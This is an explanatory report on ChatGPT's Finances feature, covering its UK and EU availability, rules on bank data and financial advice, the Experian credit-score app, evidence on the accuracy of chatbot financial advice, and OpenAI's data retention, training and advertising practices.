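Suppose someone in Leeds has £3,000 in a current account (a checking account), £40,000 in a stocks and shares ISA (a tax-free investment account), and a £150,000 mortgage on a £250,000 house. Their net worth is £143,000. A dashboard that could read only the current account would show £3,000. The user could tell ChatGPT about the rest but would have to update the figures by hand.

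This would not stop OpenAI from launching a smaller product, since it already leaves panels off the US dashboard when data is missing.

Canada is harder to explain this way, since Plaid's investment product covers it.

### Rules on access to bank data

US law has given companies like Plaid considerable freedom. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to obtain their own financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not finalize detailed rules until October 2024. Banks sued, the bureau decided to rewrite the rules, and in October 2025 a federal court blocked it from enforcing them. At the end of 2025, data companies therefore still got access largely through contracts with banks, and in some cases by using stored customer passwords. They needed no special federal license to collect the data.

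The EU and the UK have a more formal system, based on the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). The UK adopted it before leaving the EU and kept its main features. Banks must let an authorized company read a customer's payment accounts if the customer agrees. Payment accounts include current accounts and most credit cards, but generally not investments, pensions or mortgages.

PSD2 defines an "account information service" as an online service that combines information from a person's payment accounts. The Finances dashboard closely fits that definition. To offer it in Europe, OpenAI would probably have to register with a regulator or work through a company that already has permission. Plaid has permission in both the UK and the EU, so OpenAI might be able to rely on Plaid, but the two companies would still need to settle which of them was legally providing the service.

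Two other conditions would affect the product itself:

- A company that provides this service may use the account data only for the service the customer requested. OpenAI would have to make sure that its training setting complied.
- Customers must renew their permission. UK rules changed in 2022 so that they confirm it with the app every 90 days. In the EU, since 2023, they have generally had to sign in with the bank again every 180 days. A user who ignored the request would have a dashboard that stopped updating.

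These rules add work, but they also help. A British bank can't simply refuse an authorized company access to current accounts, and customers normally approve the connection with the bank itself, which reduces the need for anyone to store their password. Budgeting apps such as Emma and Snoop have operated under the UK rules for years. The rules could explain why OpenAI needed extra months to launch in Britain, but they wouldn't make a launch impossible.

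### Rules on financial advice

A company that only displays transactions faces fewer rules than one that recommends what to do with the money. In the UK, a business generally needs authorization from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to advise people on particular investments, but it can usually explain how a bond works without it. EU law regulates "personal recommendations", meaning recommendations to buy or sell a particular investment that the firm presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances.

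Finances is designed to base its answers on a person's circumstances. If a user with connected accounts asked which fund to sell, naming one would come much closer to regulated advice than an article about funds would. Much of what Finances does carries less risk, such as telling someone to spend less on restaurants, which is not investment advice in any of these places.

Advising an individual in Britain on how to pay off a consumer debt can also require separate authorization. One of the questions OpenAI suggests to US users is "What's a practical plan to pay down my credit card debt?" The company might have to remove that suggestion, restrict the answers, or obtain permission before offering the same product to British users.

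OpenAI's disclaimer says ChatGPT is not a "registered investment adviser" or "broker-dealer". These are categories in US securities law, which is some evidence that OpenAI designed the product with US law in mind. The US regulates investment advice too, but OpenAI would have to deal with different rules abroad. It could easily rewrite the disclaimer, but British or EU law may still cover a personal recommendation that comes with one.

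The main objection to this explanation is that ChatGPT already discusses money with people in Britain, who can type in their salary, savings and debts and ask for a plan. Connecting accounts makes the answer more personal and OpenAI's claim to offer only general information harder to defend, but the difference is one of degree.

None of these explanations is well established. The most likely one is that OpenAI built Finances around American records and institutions and has not yet done the country-by-country work of adapting it. This would explain why the feature is unavailable in Canada as well as Europe, and why Health has a similar limit. Rules on bank data and financial advice probably slow that work in Europe.

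### The Experian app for UK users

On August 20, 2026, the credit bureau Experian upgraded its ChatGPT app to show UK users their personal credit score, as reported in PYMNTS's *Experian Lets UK Consumers Check Credit Through ChatGPT* (2026). The app is not part of Finances.

An earlier version used anonymized data to show average credit scores by postcode and age group, according to FF News' *Experian and OpenAI Launch the UK’s First Credit Score App Inside ChatGPT*. Users had to sign up with Experian to see their own scores.

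To connect the upgraded app, a user types "@Experian" in ChatGPT and signs in to their Experian account. People without one can register free through Experian's mobile app. ChatGPT then displays a panel from Experian with:

- the user's score and the band it falls into
- the history of the score
- a breakdown of the information behind it
- a table comparing current accounts the user could open

Experian calls the UK score the "1250 Experian Credit Score", after the top of its scale. US users of Finances get a different score, which runs from 300 to 850, so an 800 is close to the maximum in the US but well short of it in the UK. UK users have to go to Experian's app or website for a full credit report or advice on improving their score.

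The biggest difference from Finances is that the AI model cannot read the user's score or use it when writing answers, Experian says, according to The Paypers. The user sees the score in a ChatGPT conversation, but Experian says it displays the score in its own logged-in environment.

In Finances, ChatGPT reads the user's data to answer questions. A US user can ask which card contributes most to their credit utilization, the share of their available credit that they are using, and ChatGPT can check the balances and limits. If a UK user asks why their credit score fell by 40 points, ChatGPT can explain common causes but can't see which applies to them, because Experian doesn't share its breakdown of the score with ChatGPT. The user can read the breakdown and type the details into the conversation.

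Experian's design therefore exposes less data but makes ChatGPT less useful. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it keeps the score from the model. PPC Land noted that Experian had published no technical specification for the separation and named no outside auditor. Experian also benefits when people go to its own services for more detail, so privacy may not be its only reason for keeping the analysis there.

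Experian cited a survey as evidence of demand. Of 691 UK adults who regularly used ChatGPT and had it on their phones, 91% said an Experian app would be helpful and 86% said they would trust it. Experian designed the survey and ran it in May, three months before the upgrade, so respondents were judging a product they couldn't yet try. Because the survey covered only ChatGPT users, its results don't represent UK adults as a whole.

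A survey by the privacy company Usercentrics, also cited by PPC Land, asked about access to financial accounts, which is closer to what Finances involves. Only 37% of 11,000 consumers in seven countries, including the UK, were comfortable with AI assistants having that access. The two results are compatible, because someone may be happy to see a credit score in ChatGPT but unwilling to share every purchase. They suggest that the Experian app's eventual popularity would be a poor guide to how many British people would connect a bank account.

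People in the UK who want ChatGPT to analyze their spending can attach a bank statement to a conversation, and the model can read and categorize the transactions. They have to attach a new statement whenever they want newer data, and they have no Finances dashboard.

Since December 2, British Plus and Pro subscribers have also been able to ask a dot to watch a recurring bill. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a dot that notices a rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. *OpenAI Dots* (Schock, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet is limited to US users for now, so a UK subscriber can't use it to approve a payment if the better deal requires one.

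## How good the answers are

There is little independent evidence of how often ChatGPT answers questions about connected accounts correctly. OpenAI published overall scores from its own test, journalists have tried ChatGPT on their own spending, and researchers have mostly tested chatbots without account data. The results suggest ChatGPT is useful for finding charges, summarizing spending and giving broad advice. It is probably less reliable when a question requires several calculations or depends on a specific tax rule.

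### OpenAI's benchmark

OpenAI built an internal benchmark of what it called challenging personal finance tasks and developed the grading criteria with experts. More than 50 finance professionals helped evaluate Finances and grade ChatGPT's performance. The score, out of 100, is a weighted combination of the experts' grades for response quality and the responses' accuracy. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model in Finances, scored 79. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI kept for the Pro plan, scored 82.5.

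Plus subscribers probably got most of their answers from the model that scored 79. A model they couldn't use scored 3.5 points higher, which is a small gain for at least $80 more a month. The difference could be larger than this average on the hardest questions. OpenAI didn't say which level of reasoning it tested, and Plus subscribers couldn't choose the highest one.

A score of 79 combines quality and accuracy, so it is not the percentage of answers that were right. If the two counted equally, a model could reach 79 with 95 for quality and 63 for accuracy, or the reverse. OpenAI published neither the weights nor the two separate scores, so someone deciding whether to trust a debt plan can't tell how accurate the answers were.

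OpenAI didn't publish the questions or error rates either, so outsiders can't tell how serious the mistakes were. Putting a bill in the wrong month does less harm than recommending a withdrawal that triggers a tax penalty. It is also unclear whether the tasks used real bank data, with its gaps and miscategorized transactions. If the graders gave the models clean, complete figures, real users probably got worse answers than the score suggests. But OpenAI chose difficult tasks, and an everyday question about last month's grocery spending should be easier.

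Origin, a competing finance app, objected that OpenAI had written, run and reported its own test. Origin's *ChatGPT Scored 82.5 on Its Own Personal Finance Benchmark* contrasts OpenAI's test with the exam for certified financial planners, on which Origin says its own product scored 98.3. The objection is fair, though Origin has an obvious interest in making it. The comparison is weaker because the scores come from different tests, and a professional exam doesn't measure how well a program reads someone's card transactions.

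GPT-5.5 also scored 60% on FinanceAgent, according to SiliconANGLE, but that benchmark covers professional work such as analyzing companies' earnings reports and has little bearing on household budgets.

### Checking the sample savings plan

The savings plan in OpenAI's launch post overstated what the user would save. The plan is detailed enough to check line by line. In the table, each monthly average is the 98-day total divided by about 3.2 months, and the calculated saving is that average minus the proposed limit.

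| Category | Spending over 98 days | Monthly average | Proposed monthly limit | Calculated saving | Saving in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $1,620 | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transportation | $1,450 | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $2,150 | $667 | $543–$652 | $16–$124 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | $420 | $130 | None | $30 | $30 |
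| Total | | | | $237–$345 | $705 |

The averages and calculated savings are not OpenAI's figures. The grocery limit is converted from the plan's weekly target of $125 to $150. The user had been spending about $154 a week on groceries, so a $150 limit would save almost nothing, and only the $125 limit would produce the saving in the plan. The plan sets no limit for subscriptions, so the table uses the plan's $30 estimate.

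Over the three months the plan covers, June to August, the user would save about $1,035, or about half of the $2,115 ChatGPT promised. With the looser grocery limit, the user would save about $710, or a third of the promised amount.

ChatGPT said it had relied mostly on February to April. If the user spent nothing in the first nine days of May, the totals cover only those three months, and the limits on dining, shopping and transportation would save about $290 a month. This narrows the gap, but the savings are still about $260 less than the $550 the plan lists for them.

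A recent jump in spending could explain the rest, but it would have to be large. To save the listed amounts, the user would have to be spending $650 a month on dining, $500 on shopping and $550 on transportation. The user could have spent that much in April if spending in the rest of the period had been 27% to 33% lower.

Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT compared the $300 shopping limit with a month of high spending and counted the difference as a saving every month. It had warned that shopping could turn into "$500–$700 months", and $500 minus $300 is the $200 it listed.

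With the $150 grocery limit, the plan's automatic $500 monthly transfer would exceed the user's actual savings by about $260 and could drain their checking account.

This single illustrative example shows that connecting accounts doesn't prevent such mistakes, but it can't show how often Finances makes them. A user could catch the problem by asking ChatGPT to show the monthly average behind each saving.

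### What journalists found

TechRadar's reviewer, Eric Hal Schwartz, tested Finances around July 1 with some personal accounts connected and asked three main questions.

The first question was how much Schwartz had spent eating out that year. ChatGPT broke the spending down by restaurant, included delivery, and pointed out a recent increase. It also found a few spikes, which Schwartz recognized as birthdays and family celebrations. The second question was about subscriptions, and ChatGPT put charges for streaming, software and other services in one list. Schwartz called this one of the most practical moments of the test.

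The third question was what had changed that month. ChatGPT picked out a few large purchases at new places and asked about them. When Schwartz said they were gifts, it concluded that they explained much of the increase and that everyday spending had stayed fairly steady. ChatGPT was right to ask, because a bank record can't show that a purchase was a gift. If it had treated the gifts as a new habit, it would have overestimated the next month's spending.

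Schwartz mentioned no errors, but the review doesn't describe checking the answers against bank statements. The answer about eating out is the most likely to contain an unnoticed error, because it required records going back to January. If a connected bank had supplied only 90 days of transactions, the total for "this year" would have started in early April.

Schwartz returned to the feature in TechRadar's *ChatGPT Plus costs me $20 a month*, published on August 25, this time asking ChatGPT to find spending that was hard to justify. After two months, Schwartz was saving about $67 in a typical month:

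- $21.98 from canceling two subscriptions
- $10 from getting an internet discount restored
- about $35 from ordering less delivery

The savings from the subscriptions and the discount alone more than covered the $20 cost of Plus. They also continue without further effort, while the delivery savings last only as long as the new habit. Some of the change in habits might have happened without ChatGPT, since anyone writing an article about their spending is likely to watch it more closely. Schwartz was pleased with the result but "wouldn't blindly trust" the tool.

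People can do some of this without connecting a bank. Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to audit my subscriptions*, from August 2026, describes how the writer collected screenshots of each subscription over several days and gave them to ChatGPT. The subscriptions cost nearly $166 a month, or almost $2,000 a year. This method works only for subscriptions the user remembers to screenshot. Finances can find forgotten ones in the card records, which is probably its clearest advantage for this task.

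### Research on saving and investment advice

The most detailed study of chatbot advice for households, *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), is fairly encouraging. The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their financial situation, one asking how much to spend and save, and one asking how to invest. They removed responses that were too vague or appeared to be AI-generated, which left 952.

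The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice for life. At each age, they matched a simulated person with a message from someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the sender's details with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 gave advice, a second model turned it into amounts to save and invest, and the simulation moved on to the next year. The simulated people faced pay changes, unemployment and uncertain investment returns, based on US data.

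By following the advice, nearly everyone had saved more than $10,000 by age 30. Almost all of them invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and reduced their proportion of shares as they aged past 45. Many of the real respondents had little saved, so the advice would have moved them closer to what economists generally recommend.

The advice was weaker on details. GPT-5.2 often chose round numbers and fixed rules instead of adapting to a person's circumstances. It advised retirees to spend too little of their savings. It recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It also let the mix of investments drift as markets moved. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar main results with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, and with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

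GPT-5.2 had no access to bank accounts in this study, only the details in each message. With a more structured message containing fuller financial details, its advice relied less on simple rules and handled changes in income better, though it still didn't rebalance investments. Finances could supply many of those details automatically, which might improve the advice. But the structured message also included instructions to act in the user's best interest and to use life cycle planning, the economic approach to spreading spending over a lifetime. The improvement may have come partly from those instructions, which most users wouldn't think to write.

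GPT-5.2 also recommended putting more into shares when it answered men's messages than when it answered women's. As a result, simulated people who followed the advice given to men had about 5% more wealth at 60. The researchers then added labels such as "I am a man" to messages that didn't mention gender. About two thirds of the difference in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from what men and women wrote, and the other third came from the label alone. Labels for race made almost no difference.

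A smaller University of Georgia study, reported in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), did find differences by race. Researchers described three invented households to seven chatbots, changing only the person's race and gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people. Recommendations also varied between chatbots. Claude recommended $37,500, about $10,000 more than the others' average.

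The two studies don't necessarily conflict on race, since they used different models and questions. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question, so a difference based on three scenarios could be partly chance. The study by Choukhmane and colleagues used far more messages, so its result is more convincing for the model it tested. The Georgia researchers still considered the advice sound overall, and all seven chatbots gave the standard retirement advice to withdraw 4% of savings a year. The Georgia study used invented people, so the chatbots had no account data.

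### Tests with right and wrong answers

Chatbots have done much worse in tests that mark specific answers right or wrong. In September 2026, the financial technology firm Saturn reported that AI models gave wrong answers to financial questions 57% of the time on average, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). Saturn tested 18 models on more than 100 types of question, asking each question up to five times, for more than 10,000 runs. On questions that needed several calculations, the average error rate was 88%.

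The average includes both free and paid models, and the paid ones generally did better. But the best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, still got 39% wrong, so no OpenAI model in the test did better. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes two of the mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 misexplained a pension tax rule in a way that could have cost a user £17,500. In answer to a question about student loans, a model invented a rule that borrowers could stop repaying if they moved abroad.

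Saturn's results are compatible with those of Choukhmane and colleagues. A chatbot can be right that a 30-year-old should save more and still get the tax on a pension contribution wrong. The 57% can't be used as an error rate for Finances, because Saturn tested models rather than OpenAI's feature, and the mistakes in the report concern British rules. The figure also depends on how strictly Saturn marked answers that were mostly right but left something out, such as an upcoming tax change. The most relevant result is the high error rate for multi-step calculations, because the sample savings plan got that kind of calculation wrong.

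The UK consumer group Which? also found frequent mistakes when it put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five AI tools in 2026. It marked each answer out of 20 on each of five qualities, including accuracy and clarity. Gemini came first with 68% overall, while ChatGPT and Perplexity tied for last with 60%. ChatGPT scored 66% for clarity but only 58% for accuracy. OpenAI didn't publish this kind of breakdown for its own benchmark.

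In tests by Which?, ChatGPT named a product that didn't exist when asked for the best savings rates. It sent someone looking for a lost pension to a service that had closed, and it used American sources to answer a travel insurance question that didn't mention the UK. The last mistake would matter less in Finances, whose users are in the United States. OpenAI told Which? that it got different results in its own testing with web search turned on.

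Accuracy also varies widely by topic. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) includes personal finance questions. On income tax planning, six closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, scored between 40% and 100%. Six open models, which anyone can download, scored between 10% and 30%. All twelve scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test had only about 20 tax questions, so one lucky answer could raise a model's score by 5 points. Luck alone still can't explain such a wide spread. A single average such as OpenAI's 79 could combine very good answers on budgeting with poor ones on tax.

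Newer models seem to be better at arithmetic. Researchers at the University of Illinois gave ChatGPT 21 situations, such as heavy medical bills or a sudden windfall, and Sterling Raskie, a certified financial planner, judged the advice. GPT-4 made fewer mathematical errors than GPT-3.5 on the same situations, according to Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026). It still failed to account for tax on lottery winnings. When the client in one scenario had secretly added 0.25% to invoices for 25 years and kept $5 million, its answer was only that this "could be considered embezzlement".

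In a shorter test, GPT-5 made even fewer mathematical mistakes, but the researchers still found its overall advice inadequate. All the models tested are older than the one Finances launched with, none had account data, and the verdict is based on one planner's judgment.

Sarah Coles, head of personal finance at the investment company AJ Bell, thinks the decision to use AI should depend on the consequences of a mistake, 金融界 reports. Coles considers AI useful for organizing a budget or finding overspending, where people can check and correct the result, but recommends professional advice for people who need substantial help. Coles said some advisers have already heard from clients who received strange suggestions from AI and wanted to know whether the damage was done.

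## What OpenAI may do with the financial data

Disconnecting a bank from ChatGPT removes the synced data, but OpenAI keeps the user's conversations about money and their financial memories until the user deletes them. OpenAI may also train its models on those conversations unless the user has turned off the setting that allows this.

### Deleting the data

Suppose someone connects a checking account in July, asks how much they spend at restaurants, and mentions that they owe their parents $4,000. On December 1 they disconnect the account. OpenAI should delete the synced balances and transactions by December 31. But the July answer, including the restaurants and amounts, stays in the chat history, and the debt may remain in ChatGPT's memory.

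| Type of data | What the user has to do | Time OpenAI allows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Synced data | Disconnect Finances or remove the account | 30 days |
| Conversations | Delete them from the chat history | 30 days |
| Financial memories | Delete them from the Finances page | 30 days, under the general rule for memories |

OpenAI's help page for Finances gives a 30-day deadline for deleting synced data and says Plaid also deletes the data associated with the ChatGPT connection within 30 days. If the customer also uses Plaid for a budgeting app, that connection continues until they end it separately. Plaid may keep some information where the law permits or requires it. OpenAI has the same 30-day deadline for deleting Experian credit reports.

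OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) sets the deadlines for conversations and memories and lists exceptions to them. OpenAI may keep data longer to deal with fraud, abuse or security problems, or to meet a legal obligation such as a subpoena. Deletion also doesn't remove conversations that OpenAI has already separated from the user's account and de-identified for training. Someone who wants to keep their finances out of training therefore needs to change the setting before the conversation.

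ChatGPT also has a general memory, separate from financial memories. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this general memory can draw on past chats and on content from connected apps such as Gmail. It is unclear whether it can also pick up details from conversations about money, so a user who wants to remove everything should check both kinds of memory. Archiving or locking a conversation only hides it.

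The 30 days start only when the user disconnects. Connected accounts sync automatically, so if someone tries Finances once and forgets about it, OpenAI will probably keep receiving their new transactions for as long as the connection works.

### Training on financial conversations

Conversations about accounts connected to Finances follow the user's training setting for the rest of ChatGPT, "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says this setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro. That passage doesn't mention Go, where the default is probably the same, but Go users may want to check.

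To turn off "Improve the model for everyone" on the web, a user opens Settings from the account menu and selects Data controls. On a phone, the user opens Settings by tapping the profile icon in the sidebar. The change applies to the user's account on both web and mobile, but voice mode has a separate control. ChatGPT keeps the chat history whether the setting is on or off.

OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, even if that user has opted out of training. This exception matters more for Finances than for most features, because a user who marks a wrong spending total with a thumbs down could let OpenAI train on every transaction ChatGPT listed. Users can avoid this by telling ChatGPT about the mistake in the conversation instead.

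OpenAI is less clear about whether it trains on the synced data. Its statements about Finances refer to training on "conversations", which could mean that it doesn't train on transactions ChatGPT never mentions. But its privacy policy treats data from connected services as user content, which OpenAI may train on unless the user opts out. The policy is therefore broad enough to allow training on synced data, although OpenAI hasn't said that it does this. The question matters much less for users who opt out.

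In May, Tom's Guide's *What sane individual feels comfortable giving this level of access to OpenAI* criticized the launch post for not explaining whether OpenAI would train on users' financial data. This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had said in the post that the training setting applied. However, it hadn't said that the setting was on by default, which most people would need to know.

Removing names may not make this kind of data anonymous. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye et al., 2015) examined three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people and found that the shop and day of just four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. Extracting a particular person's purchases from a trained language model would be much harder than picking them out of a database, but the study is still a reason to be cautious about long lists of transactions in training data.

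### Whether temporary chats can read accounts

A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, and OpenAI doesn't train on it. When Finances launched, OpenAI said these chats would not access connected accounts. That became less certain on August 27, when OpenAI introduced personalized temporary chats, which can use memories, custom instructions and plugins (ChatGPT's connections to other services).

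Temporary chats are unpersonalized by default and use no memories or plugins in that mode, so they should have no way to reach a bank account. It is unclear whether personalized temporary chats can reach one. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says they can use plugins and lists no exception for Finances, but the Finances help page, which OpenAI updated in mid-November, still says that temporary chats won't access connected accounts.

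The specific rule for Finances probably applies. But the help page sentence that states it also says temporary chats don't use memories, which has been wrong for personalized temporary chats since August. OpenAI may not have updated the sentence when it added the personalized mode, in which case it is weak evidence about how the feature works now. Users who want to be sure should choose "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message, because they can't change the mode later.

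Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, and the training setting then applies to it. Even if the user doesn't save it, OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

An unpersonalized temporary chat is useful for a question that needs only a few figures. Someone deciding whether to pay off a $6,000 loan can type in the balance and interest rate without adding either to their history. OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* tells users never to enter card numbers, security codes or PINs.

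### Advertising

OpenAI shows ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans but not on Plus or Pro, so the June expansion raised no immediate problem with ads. Free and Go users in the US got Finances in October.

OpenAI chooses ads partly based on what the user is discussing. If the user has ad personalization on, OpenAI can also use past chats, memories and the personalized responses in the current conversation, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT* page. The page doesn't mention connected financial accounts, either as a source for ads or as something OpenAI excludes.

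Financial data can therefore probably influence ads indirectly. Suppose a Go user asks what to do with spare cash, and ChatGPT replies that they have $14,000 in a checking account that pays no interest. The balance is now part of the conversation, which OpenAI can use to choose an ad. It is unknown whether the ad system can also read the synced data directly. OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't clearly rule this out, since it lets the company use personal data to personalize ads for Free and Go users, subject to their settings.

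It is also unclear whether financial memories affect ads. OpenAI describes them as a type of memory "used specifically to inform financial conversations", which suggests that they don't. But the ad control is labeled "Past chats and memory", with no mention of which memories it covers.

OpenAI has gradually allowed more advertising related to money. In April it stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations about financial advice, according to the change log in its *Ad policies* (2026). In May it began opening its ads pilot more widely to financial companies, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, but an advertising executive described such clients as "curious with a big dose of caution". By November, OpenAI could approve US advertisers in ten financial categories, including credit cards, mortgages, personal loans and brokerages. It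 bans ads for debt settlement and credit repair.

OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations that reveal "serious financial hardship" or unstable housing, so someone who says they can't pay the rent shouldn't see one. It is harder to predict whether a user with a steady job and a $9,000 credit card balance would see an ad after asking for a repayment plan. If OpenAI's system doesn't count that as serious hardship, a lender could advertise a personal loan under the answer. The loan might help if its rate were lower than the card's, but the user would see the ad because the lender had paid for it.

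After the May launch, Paolo Bietolini, an analytics engineer, objected that using personal financial data for targeted ads would allow an extraordinary level of profiling. PPC Land (2026) reported the objection and noted that OpenAI's announcement did not address it. OpenAI generally responds to concerns about ads by saying that advertisers never see conversations or memories, that they receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. But Bietolini's concern was profiling, and OpenAI could build a detailed profile without showing it to anyone. OpenAI would answer that concern much better if it stated clearly that it does not use synced data or financial memories to choose ads.

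Users can limit the use of their data in several ways:

- Turning off ad personalization stops OpenAI from using other conversations, but it can still choose ads based on the current one.
- Free users can switch to a version without ads, which has lower message limits and may lack tools such as image generation.
- Go users have to upgrade to Plus or Pro, or move down to Free and choose the version without ads.

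The last option is odd because free users can use it to remove ads from their financial conversations, but Go subscribers can't, even though they pay $8 a month.

### Stricter rules for Health and Claude

OpenAI protects medical data more strictly than financial data. It says it does not use health records that users connect to ChatGPT, or conversations that use them, to train its foundation models or target ads. OpenAI can keep those conversations out of training, so not doing the same for Finances looks like a choice rather than a technical limit.

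OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. It may consider medical records more sensitive, or find financial conversations more useful for improving its models. But bank records can reveal medical information too. Finances shows a monthly payment to a fertility clinic or a therapist like any other transaction, and the ordinary training setting applies to any conversation that mentions it.

Anthropic also seems to have chosen a stricter rule. On November 5, 2026, it announced Claude Personal Finance, a trial version for US subscribers to its Pro, Max and Ultra plans. According to *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026), it connects through Plaid and has read-only access, like Finances. It can analyze up to two years of transactions, roughly the most that Plaid lets an app request.

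The main difference between ChatGPT's finance feature and Claude's is the training rule. Maxam (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds personal finance feature to Claude* that Anthropic had confirmed it would not train models on conversations in the financial section of Claude. This is weaker evidence than a statement from Anthropic, particularly as the article is labelled "researched with AI, checked by an editor". Chen (2026) also reported, in Engadget's *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances*, that the two products have different privacy settings, which is consistent with Maxam's report.

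If Maxam is right, the difference matters most for people who never change their settings. ChatGPT users can get similar protection by opting out, but they have to know the setting exists and avoid the feedback buttons.

Claude also collects less data. It has no access to investment holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). It also can't see a user's individual retirement account or mortgage rate, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* (2026). Unless the user supplies these details, Claude can't check whether their portfolio is too risky or compare paying down a mortgage with investing.

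The companies have similar rules on deleting conversations. Anthropic's general policy for individual users is to remove a deleted chat from its storage systems within 30 days (*How long do you store my data?*). That policy isn't specific to Personal Finance and doesn't set a deadline for deleting synced bank data.

### Sharing and security

Tom's Guide also asked whether OpenAI would sell financial data. OpenAI says in its advertising principles that it never sells user data. However, its privacy policy allows it to share personal data with companies that provide services such as hosting and customer support, and "limited information" with marketing partners that help promote OpenAI's products elsewhere.

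That second kind of sharing drew criticism in the spring, when OpenAI revised the policy. A spokesperson told Adweek that the company does not share conversations with marketers but "may share limited identifiers", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow*. An identifier helps a marketing company recognize a person or device, but it doesn't contain a bank balance. Nothing in the spokesperson's reply suggests that OpenAI gives marketers synced data.

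OpenAI's privacy policy says advertisers may also tell the company about people's purchases, which helps it measure whether ads on Free and Go worked. Bank records would be even better for this because they show purchases from every shop. OpenAI hasn't said it uses bank records to measure ads, but it hasn't published a rule against it either.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1. According to PPC Land, one of the suit's central concerns was the collection of users' financial, health, relationship and location data. By then, Finances had been available for only about two weeks, and only to Pro subscribers, so the complaint is better understood as an objection to the collection of what people tell ChatGPT in general. PPC Land's article includes no reply from OpenAI to the suit. In the launch post for Finances, OpenAI said it had built the feature to respect users' privacy and keep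 them in control of their information.

Tom's Guide also asked what would protect users after a data breach. OpenAI says it takes "commercially reasonable" security measures and warns that no internet transmission is fully secure. It points to Plaid's security certifications, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Certification means an outside auditor has checked how a company manages risk. It doesn't guarantee that a breach won't happen or establish who would compensate customers if one did.

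In 2022 Plaid settled a privacy class action for $58 million. The plaintiffs alleged that Plaid had collected more bank data than apps needed and had used login screens that looked like the banks' own. Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed to delete some data and explain its practices more clearly.

Because Finances is read-only, a thief who broke into someone's ChatGPT account couldn't use it to take money from that person's bank account. The thief could still learn where the person shops, how much they owe and when they get paid, which would help in writing a convincing fake message from the bank. OpenAI recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in. Since September, users have also been able to review recent sign-ins.

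Keverenge reports that Bank of America has warned customers not to share their banking passwords with AI assistants. Finances users don't need to, because they sign in through their bank or Plaid. The warning would apply to someone who typed a bank password into a conversation, where it would stay until they deleted it.

### US law on shared bank data

No single US law sets out what a chatbot company may do with bank data that a customer chooses to share. The main federal law on financial privacy, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, applies to "financial institutions", a term that includes many companies that aren't banks, such as those that mainly process financial data or give financial advice.

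Plaid very likely qualifies, because moving financial data is its main business. It is less clear whether OpenAI does. Finances does some of the work of a financial planner, but it is a small part of a general chatbot, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is not an investment adviser.

A company that qualifies must tell customers what information it collects and shares, and must generally let them opt out before it gives their information to unrelated companies for purposes such as marketing. It also needs a written security program. If a breach exposes the unencrypted information of at least 500 customers, a company under the Federal Trade Commission's authority must notify the commission within 30 days of discovering the breach.

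The act can also restrict companies that receive data from a financial institution. If a customer agrees to share information for a particular purpose, the recipient generally has to use it only for that purpose. Showing customers their own spending clearly fits. Training a general AI model is harder to justify, especially if the only sign of consent is a setting that was on by default. OpenAI could answer that it discloses the setting and lets people turn it off.

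The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 rule on access to bank data would have limited companies to collecting, using and keeping the data reasonably necessary for the service the customer requested. Improving that service would have counted as necessary, but targeted advertising and selling the data would not. OpenAI might therefore have been able to use the data to improve Finances but not to train models for unrelated tasks. Customers would also have had to renew their permission every year.

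Because of the October 2025 court order, companies did not have to follow those limits when OpenAI was preparing to launch Finances. Even without the order, the rule would have applied mainly to checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards, and not to brokerage accounts or mortgages.

State laws fill some of the gaps. California, for example, gives residents the right to see and delete personal information that large companies hold about them, and to stop its sale. But its law exempts information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and many other states exempt financial institutions entirely. If Finances counted as a financial service under federal law, its users could gain federal protections but lose some state rights over the same data.

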